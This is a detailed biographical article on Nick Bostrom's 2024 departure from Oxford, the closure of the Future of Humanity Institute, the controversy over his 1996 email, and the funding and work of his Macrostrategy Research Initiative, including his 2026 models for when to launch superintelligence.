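# Nick Bostrom's 2024 departure from Oxford and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative

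## How Bostrom left Oxford

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who writes about humanity's long-term prospects and how advanced technology could affect them. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. He directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024, and he left the university the same year. He now works through a small nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative (MRI). Macrostrategy is the study of how present-day actions may connect to long-term outcomes for humanity.

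FHI began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) writes that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. One of them was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who stayed until the end. In the institute's official history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that FHI received £1.3 million from Martin's first grant and its extensions between 2006 and 2012.

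The early work dealt mostly with the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human abilities. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, gradually became the main subject. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on artificial intelligence grew into *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a bestseller about what might happen if people built an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good), gave £13.3 million. Sandberg calls this the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had then received. Just before the pandemic FHI had around 40 staff.

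In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said it had helped start effective altruism, research on AI alignment and AI governance, and longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Sandberg, however, writes that FHI was often one early actor among several, that people outside it did much of the work of building these fields, and that one of its main services was to give them a stable place to meet.

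FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled the institute's hiring, contracts and grants. FHI's researchers had no teaching duties and worked on temporary contracts. The faculty could therefore stop hiring, let those contracts run out and empty the institute without dismissing anyone, which is roughly what happened.

### The freeze and the move to Trajan House

The Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, according to Sandberg and the institute's closing statement. Ough says the university froze hiring late that year. The Faculty is part of the university, so the accounts may differ only in wording, but they leave unclear how high up the decision was made. Oxford did not mention a freeze in its public statements on the closure, so the evidence for its date and extent comes from FHI's people. The reasons for the freeze are disputed.

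FHI negotiated occasional exceptions to the freeze and continued its work. The biosafety team advised on the pandemic, and Sandberg and others began new research on digital minds and on the physical limits of what future civilisations could achieve. But FHI's staff were on temporary contracts, so it lost people every year and could seldom replace them. It also could not take on new research scholars, which cut off the two-year programme for young researchers that had been its main way of finding talent. A large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent.

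In 2021 the Governance of AI Program, by then FHI's largest team, left the university and became an independent organisation. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the scholars' programme, quit that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, left in June 2022. By then, Ough reports, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, and the Faculty covered a fraction of Singh's hours with a part-time administrator on secondment.

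During this period, in 2021, FHI moved from Littlegate House, the cramped office building in the centre of Oxford where it had been based for most of its existence, to Trajan House on the city's outskirts. It shared the new building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. Boxes stood unopened for months, and senior staff came in less often. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death".

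Looking for a solution, senior staff discussed keeping Bostrom in charge of research and handing management to a chief executive. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university altogether, and held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. None of these plans went ahead. Leaving was the option they had the most control over, but they valued the connection with Oxford and were reluctant to give it up.

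### The 1996 email

At the start of 2023 an old email made Bostrom's own position precarious too. He had sent it in 1996, as a student, to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to improve human biology and lengthen life), in a thread about offensive styles of communication. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reproduces most of the text. Bostrom wrote that he liked blunt, "objective" statements, and liked them more the more repugnant they sounded, provided they were logically correct. His example was a cruder wording of the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, and he added that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He said that, from his reading, he thought black people probably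 had a lower average IQ, but that he might have the facts wrong. He then used a racial slur to express what he thought most people would hear in such a sentence. He concluded that members of the list might enjoy this sort of provocation, but that with outsiders it would work badly and might do the speaker some harm.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become one of the movement's harshest critics, found the email in the archive. Bostrom heard that it was likely to come out and published it first, in *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023. He explained that he expected others to use the worst of his old messages in "smear campaigns" and wanted to get ahead of them. He called the email disgusting and the slur repulsive, wrote that it did not accurately represent his views "then or now", and said that he had already apologised on the list within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote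 that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care leads to deeply unfair differences in outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. On whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, he said that the question was outside his expertise and did not particularly interest him, and he left it to people who knew more. He rejected eugenics as most people understand the word, but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

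Much of the criticism concerned the apology. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that Bostrom had not explicitly apologised for the substance of his remarks about IQ. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor to *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* thought the apology read as damage control, paid little attention to the people it was addressed to, and contained a dog whistle in its passage on genetics. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology together as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism.

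Bostrom also had defenders. In the replies to another forum post, *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a commenter who described themselves as black and Nigerian called the email distasteful but wrote that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of him, because he had not professed more acceptable views than the ones he held. The critics and this defender both seem to have read the passage on genetics as a refusal to take back the factual claim, but they disagreed about whether that refusal was honest or evasive. His wording does not quite settle the question, because he rejected the email "utterly" and then declined to say whether part of what it asserted was false.

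The reaction at Oxford was quick. Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year student of philosophy, politics and economics, told Cherwell that she was disgusted and that the email had tainted her time at the university. Deborah Ogunnoiki, who studied classics and philosophy, felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students. A university spokesperson said that the university and the Faculty were investigating, and also condemned the views "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty published a statement saying that it did not moderate its members' opinions but had no room for hate speech, and that the Faculty Board rejected both the views and the language. The Board said the views had come to light in both the email and the "recent apology", which suggests that the apology had not satisfied it.

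The university suspended Bostrom for the length of the investigation. Ough reports that Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work during that time. The university would not discuss the institute's future with the staff either, because it regarded that as a matter for the director. As a result, the institute, which was shrinking and under a hiring freeze, had nobody who could speak for it for much of 2023.

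In its finding of 10 August 2023, Oxford told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or a holder of racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. It also credited him with acknowledging the distress he had caused and beginning a process of reflection and self-education. These details come from a passage, with one marked omission, that Bostrom himself added to the apology. The passage contains no ruling on whether the email or the apology broke any university rule, and it does not address the factual claim that the critics cared about. Bostrom returned to his duties in August, the same month the company behind MRI was registered.

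### Contracts, closure and departure

His return did not save the institute. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining FHI staff. FHI writes in its closing statement that the Faculty "decided" this, while Sandberg writes that the Faculty "announced" it, and the two may have happened on different days. The decision would leave FHI without staff, but it did not formally close the institute, which happened some months later.

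It is unclear how the staff learned that the institute would close. Hammond told Ough that one day in March 2024 a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House, said that FHI was closing down and asked for the computer back. Hammond said he was not even surprised to hear it from the IT department. If the Faculty had announced the end of the contracts months earlier, either the announcement had not reached everyone or the staff had not taken it to mean the end of the institute. Some of Hammond's colleagues soon knew the exact date. Sandberg's final report, which Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* dates to 12 April, describes the closure in the past tense four days before it happened.

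FHI closed on 16 April 2024. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student paper Cherwell, quotes a university spokesperson as saying that Oxford had "taken the difficult decision" to close the institute, and reports that the spokesperson thanked the research team for an important contribution. The local press attributed the closure to the Faculty instead, and FHI's people say the Faculty alone ended the contracts. The remaining staff and some friends held a wake in a pub, where Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of Bostrom's earliest recruits, reminded them that FHI had lasted far longer than the three years it was first funded for. Ord then put the closing statement on its website.

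Bostrom's own departure from Oxford is a third event, and much less is public about it. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists two posts that ended in 2024: the directorship of FHI and a professorship in the Faculty of Philosophy that he had held since 2008. Closing the institute abolished the directorship but did not automatically end the professorship, for which he gives only the year it ended. The author's note on his web page for *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after a successful transition to superintelligence, still presented him as an Oxford professor on 18 March 2024, though publicity copy is weak evidence of employment. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, he left after the closure. In the biography on his website, Bostrom writes only that he was a professor "until recently".

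None of these accounts gives the day, notice or terms of Bostrom's departure, and none uses the word "resigned". Resignation is still the natural reading, because he sounds glad to have left. But the late 2023 decision covered "the remaining FHI staff", and it is unclear whether that included Bostrom, the director. He gave up a job he could have kept if his professorship was a separate appointment, but resigning would have been closer to a formality if it depended on the same funding and contracts as everyone else's.

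Bostrom was abroad working on a book when he learned of the closure. He later told Ough that it came as a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out" slowly. He called the situation with the Faculty "intolerable", but he spoke gently of the individuals there and said he felt privileged to have worked among such talented people. Asked in 2024 what he would do after the publicity for *Deep Utopia* was over, he said, "I feel I've had my fill of academia." He added that he was "now a free man", enjoyed it very much, and was in no hurry to give that up.

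## Why the institute was closed

Oxford has never publicly given a specific reason for closing FHI. A university spokesperson quoted by Oxford Times said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The spokesperson added that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. A spokesperson also spoke to Cherwell of a "difficult decision" but did not explain further. When Ough later sent the university a detailed list of questions, it replied with the statement about structures.

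Oxford seems to have said a little more in private. Bostrom told Ough that, according to the university, it did not have the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has declined to answer questions, so its silence confirms very little. The reason is believable. Sandberg, explaining why so much of the 2018 grant stayed unspent, mentions the Faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring as well as the freeze. But it does not explain why FHI needed more administration than the Faculty could or would supply. The people involved have offered roughly four answers. None of them is a lack of money, since FHI had millions of pounds it could not use.

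### Bureaucracy and the pressure to conform

Bostrom blames the Faculty. In a statement to the Guardian, which the Oxford Times also printed, he said that FHI eventually came under "a pressure to conform" and that "there was a death by bureaucracy". On this account, FHI depended on hiring unusual people quickly and moving them between subjects, which the Faculty's rules made slow and the freeze then made nearly impossible.

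The freeze is the best evidence for this account. It explains how FHI shrank, but not why the Faculty imposed it.

FHI's staff also had many stories of everyday obstruction. According to Sandberg, it took reading and writing 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account within the Faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. One administrator jokingly made that amount of work a unit called "the Oxford".

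A more serious case arose during Covid. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a forecasting project during the first wave of the pandemic. This was apparently the project that Sandberg said supplied analysis to officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Philanthropists offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that the crisis and academic grant-making ran on different timescales, a milder complaint than an accusation of hostility.

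In a November 2024 magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough reports that every former FHI employee he spoke to thought the Faculty had designed the freeze and related measures to throttle their work. Bostrom told him that by 2019 or 2020 there were new rules and procedures meant to "throw sand into the gears". Several staff members said relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. One former colleague wondered whether philosophers who competed for status had come to resent FHI.

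This account is weakest where it infers intent from slowness. An administration that needs 308 emails to pay out a grant may be just as slow with everyone. Almost all the witnesses worked for FHI, and Timpson chose not to comment. It is also hard to blame one person for what happened in 2018, because FHI received its largest grant that year and started both its scholars' programme and its doctoral scholarships. FHI must have begun to ask much more of the Faculty at about the time the chair changed.

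Two people from outside FHI partly supported its side of the story when they spoke to Ough. An academic with links to the Faculty said that paperwork had killed the institute, and a don from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". Both spoke anonymously, and neither seems to have taken part in the decision.

Bostrom has not always given bureaucracy as the main reason for the closure. Before the closure became public, he added a note to his website, which the forum user barkbellowroar copied. He wrote that there was now much broader support for FHI's kind of work and that the institute had "basically served out its purpose". He mentioned the Faculty's "increasingly stifling" bureaucracy only in a parenthesis. He may just have been more diplomatic while he still worked at Oxford.

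### FHI's own conduct

Some of the people who helped build FHI put part of the blame on the institute itself, and their involvement gives their testimony some weight. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became the founding executive director of a sibling centre at Cambridge, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

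The offences Ough lists in his magazine article are small. The university reproved staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. A lapse like this would not close an institute by itself, but each one took up an administrator's time and tried their patience, and FHI later needed those administrators' help with hiring and grants.

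In a section of his report headed "Where we failed", Sandberg writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. He says it also made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. As it grew, it also failed to replace its early informal structure with one suited to its size.

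He does not identify the messages, but one may have been an appeal to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to argue to the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. The Faculty presumably saw it as an attempt to go over its head with a funder's help.

When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he criticized Bostrom himself in a letter to him, which he also shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone but serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated badly and was disinclined to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had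 harmed the institute.

The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", attributed it to effective altruism's culture of extreme openness, and said it "set us back administratively by about a year". These remarks do not answer the charge that he had neglected the Faculty. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had hoped to help FHI become "the best version of itself".

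Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI, told Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden signs that something was wrong. In her view, stubbornness may be useful in a philosopher but is less so in someone who has to lead an institute in a "deeply political" landscape.

Better manners, however, would probably not have saved FHI. The freeze began before Cotton-Barratt wrote his letter, so the letter could only have made an existing problem worse. Ough does not date the approach to the vice-chancellor, so the approach may have been a response to the Faculty's restrictions rather than a cause of them. A former colleague also described Bostrom as "an extreme stickler for rules", which does not quite fit the view that he thought himself above them.

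FHI neglected its relationship with the Faculty because Bostrom had built the institute to protect researchers, himself included, from the distractions of university life. This worked well for years, and the drawback became clear only when FHI needed allies in the Faculty.

### Reputation

The timing made some people suspect scandal. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked whether the closure was partly a consequence of Bostrom's "personal controversies". His 1996 email had surfaced in January 2023. In November 2022, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed in a huge fraud.

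FHI had some exposure to FTX. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022 it seemed that every other person at Trajan House, including FHI staff, was travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning a large programme of longtermist philanthropy. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. Bankman-Fried's disgrace then damaged effective altruism and the people associated with it. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism also thought that Oxford had a "weird beef" with the movement that came from a personal grudge.

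The trouble began before either scandal. The freeze started in 2020, about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email surfaced. FHI's staff were worried even earlier. One of them told Ough that in 2019 staff had brainstormed existential risks to FHI itself, writing ideas in a shared document and voting on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. A commenter in the forum thread, who had been consulted in a review of FHI's position within Oxford before the email came out, said that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" by then.

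The scandals could still have influenced the final decision, since both came before the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom told Ough that the university said no when he asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure. His is the only account of that exchange. The university had just accepted his apology as sincere, so it would have had good reason not to mention the email even if it had mattered. But there is no direct evidence that it did.

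The email affair may also have hurt FHI, even if nobody closed it for that reason. Because Bostrom was suspended, the institute lost months in which it might have negotiated a solution. One former member of FHI told Ough that the email and the argument over the apology had further damaged the institute's reputation. That would have made it harder to find anyone in Oxford willing to take it in.

### Size, disciplines and measures of success

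Another possible explanation, which puts little blame on anyone, is that FHI had grown too big for the Faculty and too different from it. According to Ough, it had become larger than the Faculty, attracted more money and attention, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. In practice, the insistence on conventional academic credentials also kept FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

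Bostrom gave Ough a caricature of the Faculty's approach to hiring, in which it appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, appoints someone else to do the same. That is a sensible way to staff a degree course, but it did not suit FHI, which liked to open up neglected subjects and move on once others had taken them up.

FHI and the Faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The difference had mattered less when FHI had little money. In its early years, Sandberg writes, its researchers felt strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise, and they published 40 journal articles between November 2005 and July 2007. Later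 donors attached fewer conditions, so FHI had less need to meet the Faculty's standards, but the Faculty still had to process its contracts and grants.

Short contracts made it easy for FHI to lose its staff, but FHI had chosen to use them. Sandberg explains that firing people at Oxford was "basically impossible", so contracts of two or three years allowed FHI to take a chance on unusual candidates. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired, so the system worked only as long as it could replace those who left.

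The most useful comparison is with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI, had offices in the same building and took money from the same foundation. It was also closely tied to effective altruism, since it employed William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Yet GPI carried on while FHI was frozen. Some time after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two further grants to GPI, totalling £2,395,000, and routed them through Oxford University and a charity called Effective Ventures Foundation.

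Oxford was able to host GPI, a big-picture institute with links to effective altruism, and to accept Open Philanthropy's money for it. Ough calls GPI less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". GPI's publication list supports him, with many papers in established philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. The comparison is good evidence that the mismatch mattered, and it counts against a general hostility to effective altruism. But GPI may also have been better at dealing with administrators, and the comparison cannot show how much each factor mattered.

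GPI, which Ough said had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, later closed too, at the end of July 2025. Its closing web page gives no reason. The Faculty may have been unable to sustain even a more conventional institute of this kind, or the closure may have had to do with funding or staff. Either way, the Faculty's different treatment of the two institutes between 2020 and 2024 still needs explaining.

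A new lab casts further doubt on the reason Oxford gave Bostrom. Within four months of closing FHI, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab, also in the Faculty of Philosophy, and promised a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab as a replacement for FHI that would have an entirely new staff and defer much more to classical philosophy, but he offers no direct evidence of that purpose. Still, if the Faculty had room for the lab, it cannot have lacked capacity for all work of this kind. It may have lacked capacity only for FHI, which was large, complicated and hard to administer.

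### The escapes that failed

FHI's senior staff discussed several rescue plans, each for a different problem. Appointing a chief executive would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's criticism of the management. Moving to a college or to Physics would have taken FHI out of the Faculty of Philosophy, but only leaving the university would have freed it from Oxford's rules.

FHI's staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the talks with Physics. Ough reports the suspicion but no evidence for it. The suspicion is also a little odd, because a faculty that wanted to be rid of FHI would have had good reason to let it move to Physics. Physics may have decided on its own not to take the institute.

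Sandberg writes that the Governance of AI Program left to escape the Faculty's restrictions and went on to great success. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. Most of the staff had not yet left then, and FHI would have had far more to take with it.

### How the explanations fit together

These accounts are mostly compatible. FHI's size and unusual aims made friction with the Faculty likely. The Faculty's slow rules and FHI's poor diplomacy made it worse, and the freeze then led to a steady loss of staff. The scandals came late and could have removed any remaining reluctance to close the institute. The reason Oxford gave Bostrom, that FHI was too much work to manage, fits both sides' complaints, since the rules may have been burdensome, FHI's staff may have ignored them, or both.

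The explanations differ mainly over intent. FHI's former staff believe the Faculty set out to stifle the institute, while the other explanations require only that the Faculty lost patience with it. The Faculty could settle this by explaining why it imposed the freeze, but it has not done so.

At the wake, Ord said that FHI's closure had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Ough does not record which causes Ord had in mind. The freeze would probably have closed the institute by itself if it had lasted. It is much less clear that FHI's bad manners, the email or the mismatch with the Faculty would have done so without the freeze.

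## What the Macrostrategy Research Initiative is and does

MRI takes its name from a kind of research that Bostrom pioneered and made central to FHI. Macrostrategy is more general than most work on which causes deserve money or attention. A macrostrategy researcher might ask whether this century matters unusually much for humanity's future, or whether some future invention could make civilisation easy to destroy, and then what the answer means for priorities today.

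Sandberg quotes an April 2006 progress report in which Bostrom called FHI's research agenda "opportunistic". FHI would choose questions that it could analyse and whose answers would do most to improve "humanity's ability to navigate its future". There were far more such questions than its few researchers could study, so one of the first things they discussed was how to set priorities.

### Crucial considerations

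Priorities for the very long term are hard to set, partly because noticing a single overlooked fact or argument can radically change which course of action looks best. Bostrom calls such a fact or argument a "crucial consideration". He gave a talk on the idea, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), at an effective altruism conference in Oxford.

His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" contains a good example. If humanity could one day settle other star systems and support vast numbers of happy lives, each year of delay in developing the technology would lose many of those lives, but extinction would lose all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's future could last a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, a hundredth of it, as much as ten million years of delay would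 lose. Someone who cares equally about all future lives should therefore put safety far ahead of speed when developing technology.

The argument holds only if the interests of people who do not yet exist count. In 2026 Bostrom published a paper in which he leaves those people out and gives very different advice.

### The company and its money

MRI is a UK company registered as Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited. Its Companies House entry lists one officer, Toby Newberry, who became its director on 7 August 2023 and gave his occupation as chief of staff. The entry shows no resignations, so Bostrom had not been a director in the legal sense.

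Newberry's appointment came eight months before FHI closed. Bostrom dates his post at MRI from 2024, but the company began earlier. The register does not record the reason for this timing, and the date alone does not show that Bostrom had already decided to leave Oxford.

Bostrom was using the new affiliation in public by 11 July 2024, when he recorded an interview with the journalist Robert Wright for NonZero Newsletter (2024). A July 2025 copy of his CV lists him as MRI's founder and principal researcher. By September 2026, his web page *Media resources and contact information* gave his title as director of research. The change might mean he now directs other researchers, or it might just be a new name for the same job.

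Some of MRI's money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who makes grants on the advice of evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $154,000 for MRI's general support, and the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists one of $60,000. The fund had already awarded MRI larger advances, which it calls speculation grants, of $170,000 in the first round and $80,000 in the second. When an advance exceeds the final recommendation, the fund counts the excess as extra money paid out, so MRI probably received only the advance each time, or $250,000 in all.

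The 2024 money went through Lightcone Infrastructure, an American nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong. In 2025 the fund named MRI's own company as the recipient.

These sums are small compared with FHI's 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy, and they would pay for only a few people. None of these records includes MRI's total budget, the name of any researcher other than Bostrom, or a research programme. What Bostrom has written and said since he left Oxford is therefore the best guide to what MRI does.

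### Bostrom's work since 2024

*Deep Utopia* came out about three weeks before FHI closed, so it belongs to Bostrom's Oxford years. His CV lists two newer papers. "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" is a working paper dated only 2024, so he may have written some of it at Oxford. "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", written with Carl Shulman and due to appear in a Cambridge journal in 2025, continues a subject the two had already written about while Bostrom was at FHI. In 2026 he added a long working paper on when to build superintelligence. His media page mentions a forthcoming book on an undisclosed topic.

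It is hard to say which of these count as MRI's work. The title page of the 2026 paper gives Bostrom's personal website and no institution, and his CV lists no affiliation for the other two. MRI's general-support grants may have helped pay for his time, but he publishes under his own name. Some of his old colleagues still help him informally. In the 2026 paper he thanks Sandberg, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for their comments, though Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter had criticised his leadership.

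The papers match what Bostrom says in interviews. In September 2025, Al-Sibai reported on Bostrom's conversation with the London Standard in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025). Bostrom named four challenges for advanced AI: aligning it with human values, governing its use, respecting the moral status of digital minds, and making sure that a superintelligence gets along with any others that exist. Al-Sibai interpreted the last as a role for humans as peacekeepers between alien superintelligences, but in the quoted words Bostrom said only that, if such beings exist, our own superintelligence should be able to get along with them.

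In the same interview he said "the goal is full unemployment", and that people would need sources of self-worth other than working for a living. He also thought completely reorganising society could be good. Al-Sibai took this as a partial change of mind, as Bostrom had called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. Wright's interview the year before had a segment on whether Bostrom had "flipped on AI doom". But he still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, and in his 2026 paper he asks how much of that risk would be worth taking.

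### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) was circulating by February 2026, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced part of the abstract in a post of the same name. Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery that may kill the patient but is the only chance of surviving a fatal disease. The disease corresponds to the fact that everyone alive today will otherwise eventually die.

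Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of people who already exist count. He also sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

The first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching gives people more years on average as long as the chance of failure is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

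The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the 40 that people already expect, the threshold would fall to 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections, but the figure is an assumption about future medicine. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the figure in a headline that November, but added that the estimate was hypothetical and had no clinical evidence behind it.

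The choice is also not just between now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's second model finds the date that gives existing people the most years on average:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the best number of years to wait before launching, p₀ is the risk that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before a launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

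Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best wait is then about eight months. Waiting a year would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of two percentage points, but each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Those who died would miss out on the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is about 80% likely, so the loss is also about two points. The gain is slightly larger at first, but it shrinks as the risk falls, and waiting soon stops being worthwhile.

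If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. But if it starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the model recommends launching at once, because waiting would achieve so little. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and the recommendation changes when Bostrom adds more realistic assumptions about what people want:

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
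|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Wait 8.1 months | Launch at once |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 29.1 years |
| As above, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| As above, and extra years matter less in a longer life | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 4.4 years |

Discounting favours delay here because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future and count for little, while the loss from dying soon is almost as large as before. A better life after the launch favours launching earlier. Bostrom stresses that most of the delays are modest. The table also shows that a reasonable change in one assumption can move the best date by decades.

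### Why the best plan may include a pause

In the models so far, safety research is equally productive at all times. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can do, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. He calls this speedup a "safety windfall". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress slows again. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to pause for 9.4 months after AGI arrives and then launch. If it starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

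The same reasoning also favors reaching AGI sooner. Bostrom sums up the strategy of arriving quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If someone could also control when AGI arrived, the best plan under the model, for either starting risk, would be to skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

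Safety tests make a fixed date less useful, because developers can launch when the results are good and wait when they are bad. In the five-year scenario, when developers don't initially know how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Bostrom points out that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

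He is more doubtful about pauses in practice. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. Computing power might also keep growing during a pause, making progress dangerously sudden afterwards. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, so such a pause would be short. He also sees some hope in a brief, verified halt agreed between the United States and China.

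### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong and noted at the top that he had left out important factors. He had planned to analyse the question from the point of view of all future generations too, but the paper had grown too long, and he wrote that this analysis "might never get done".

Much of the criticism there concerned this omission. Jan Kulveit, who had worked at FHI, objected that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for relatives, and that this concern works in both directions, since people who want to protect their grandchildren may also want to save their parents. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed the analysis he had set aside.

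Another commenter argued that the person-affecting assumption determines the answer before any calculation. Bostrom said that he would not endorse the assumption as a complete moral view, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament". He noted that several of his earlier papers had explored the opposite assumption, and argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than all possible future people.

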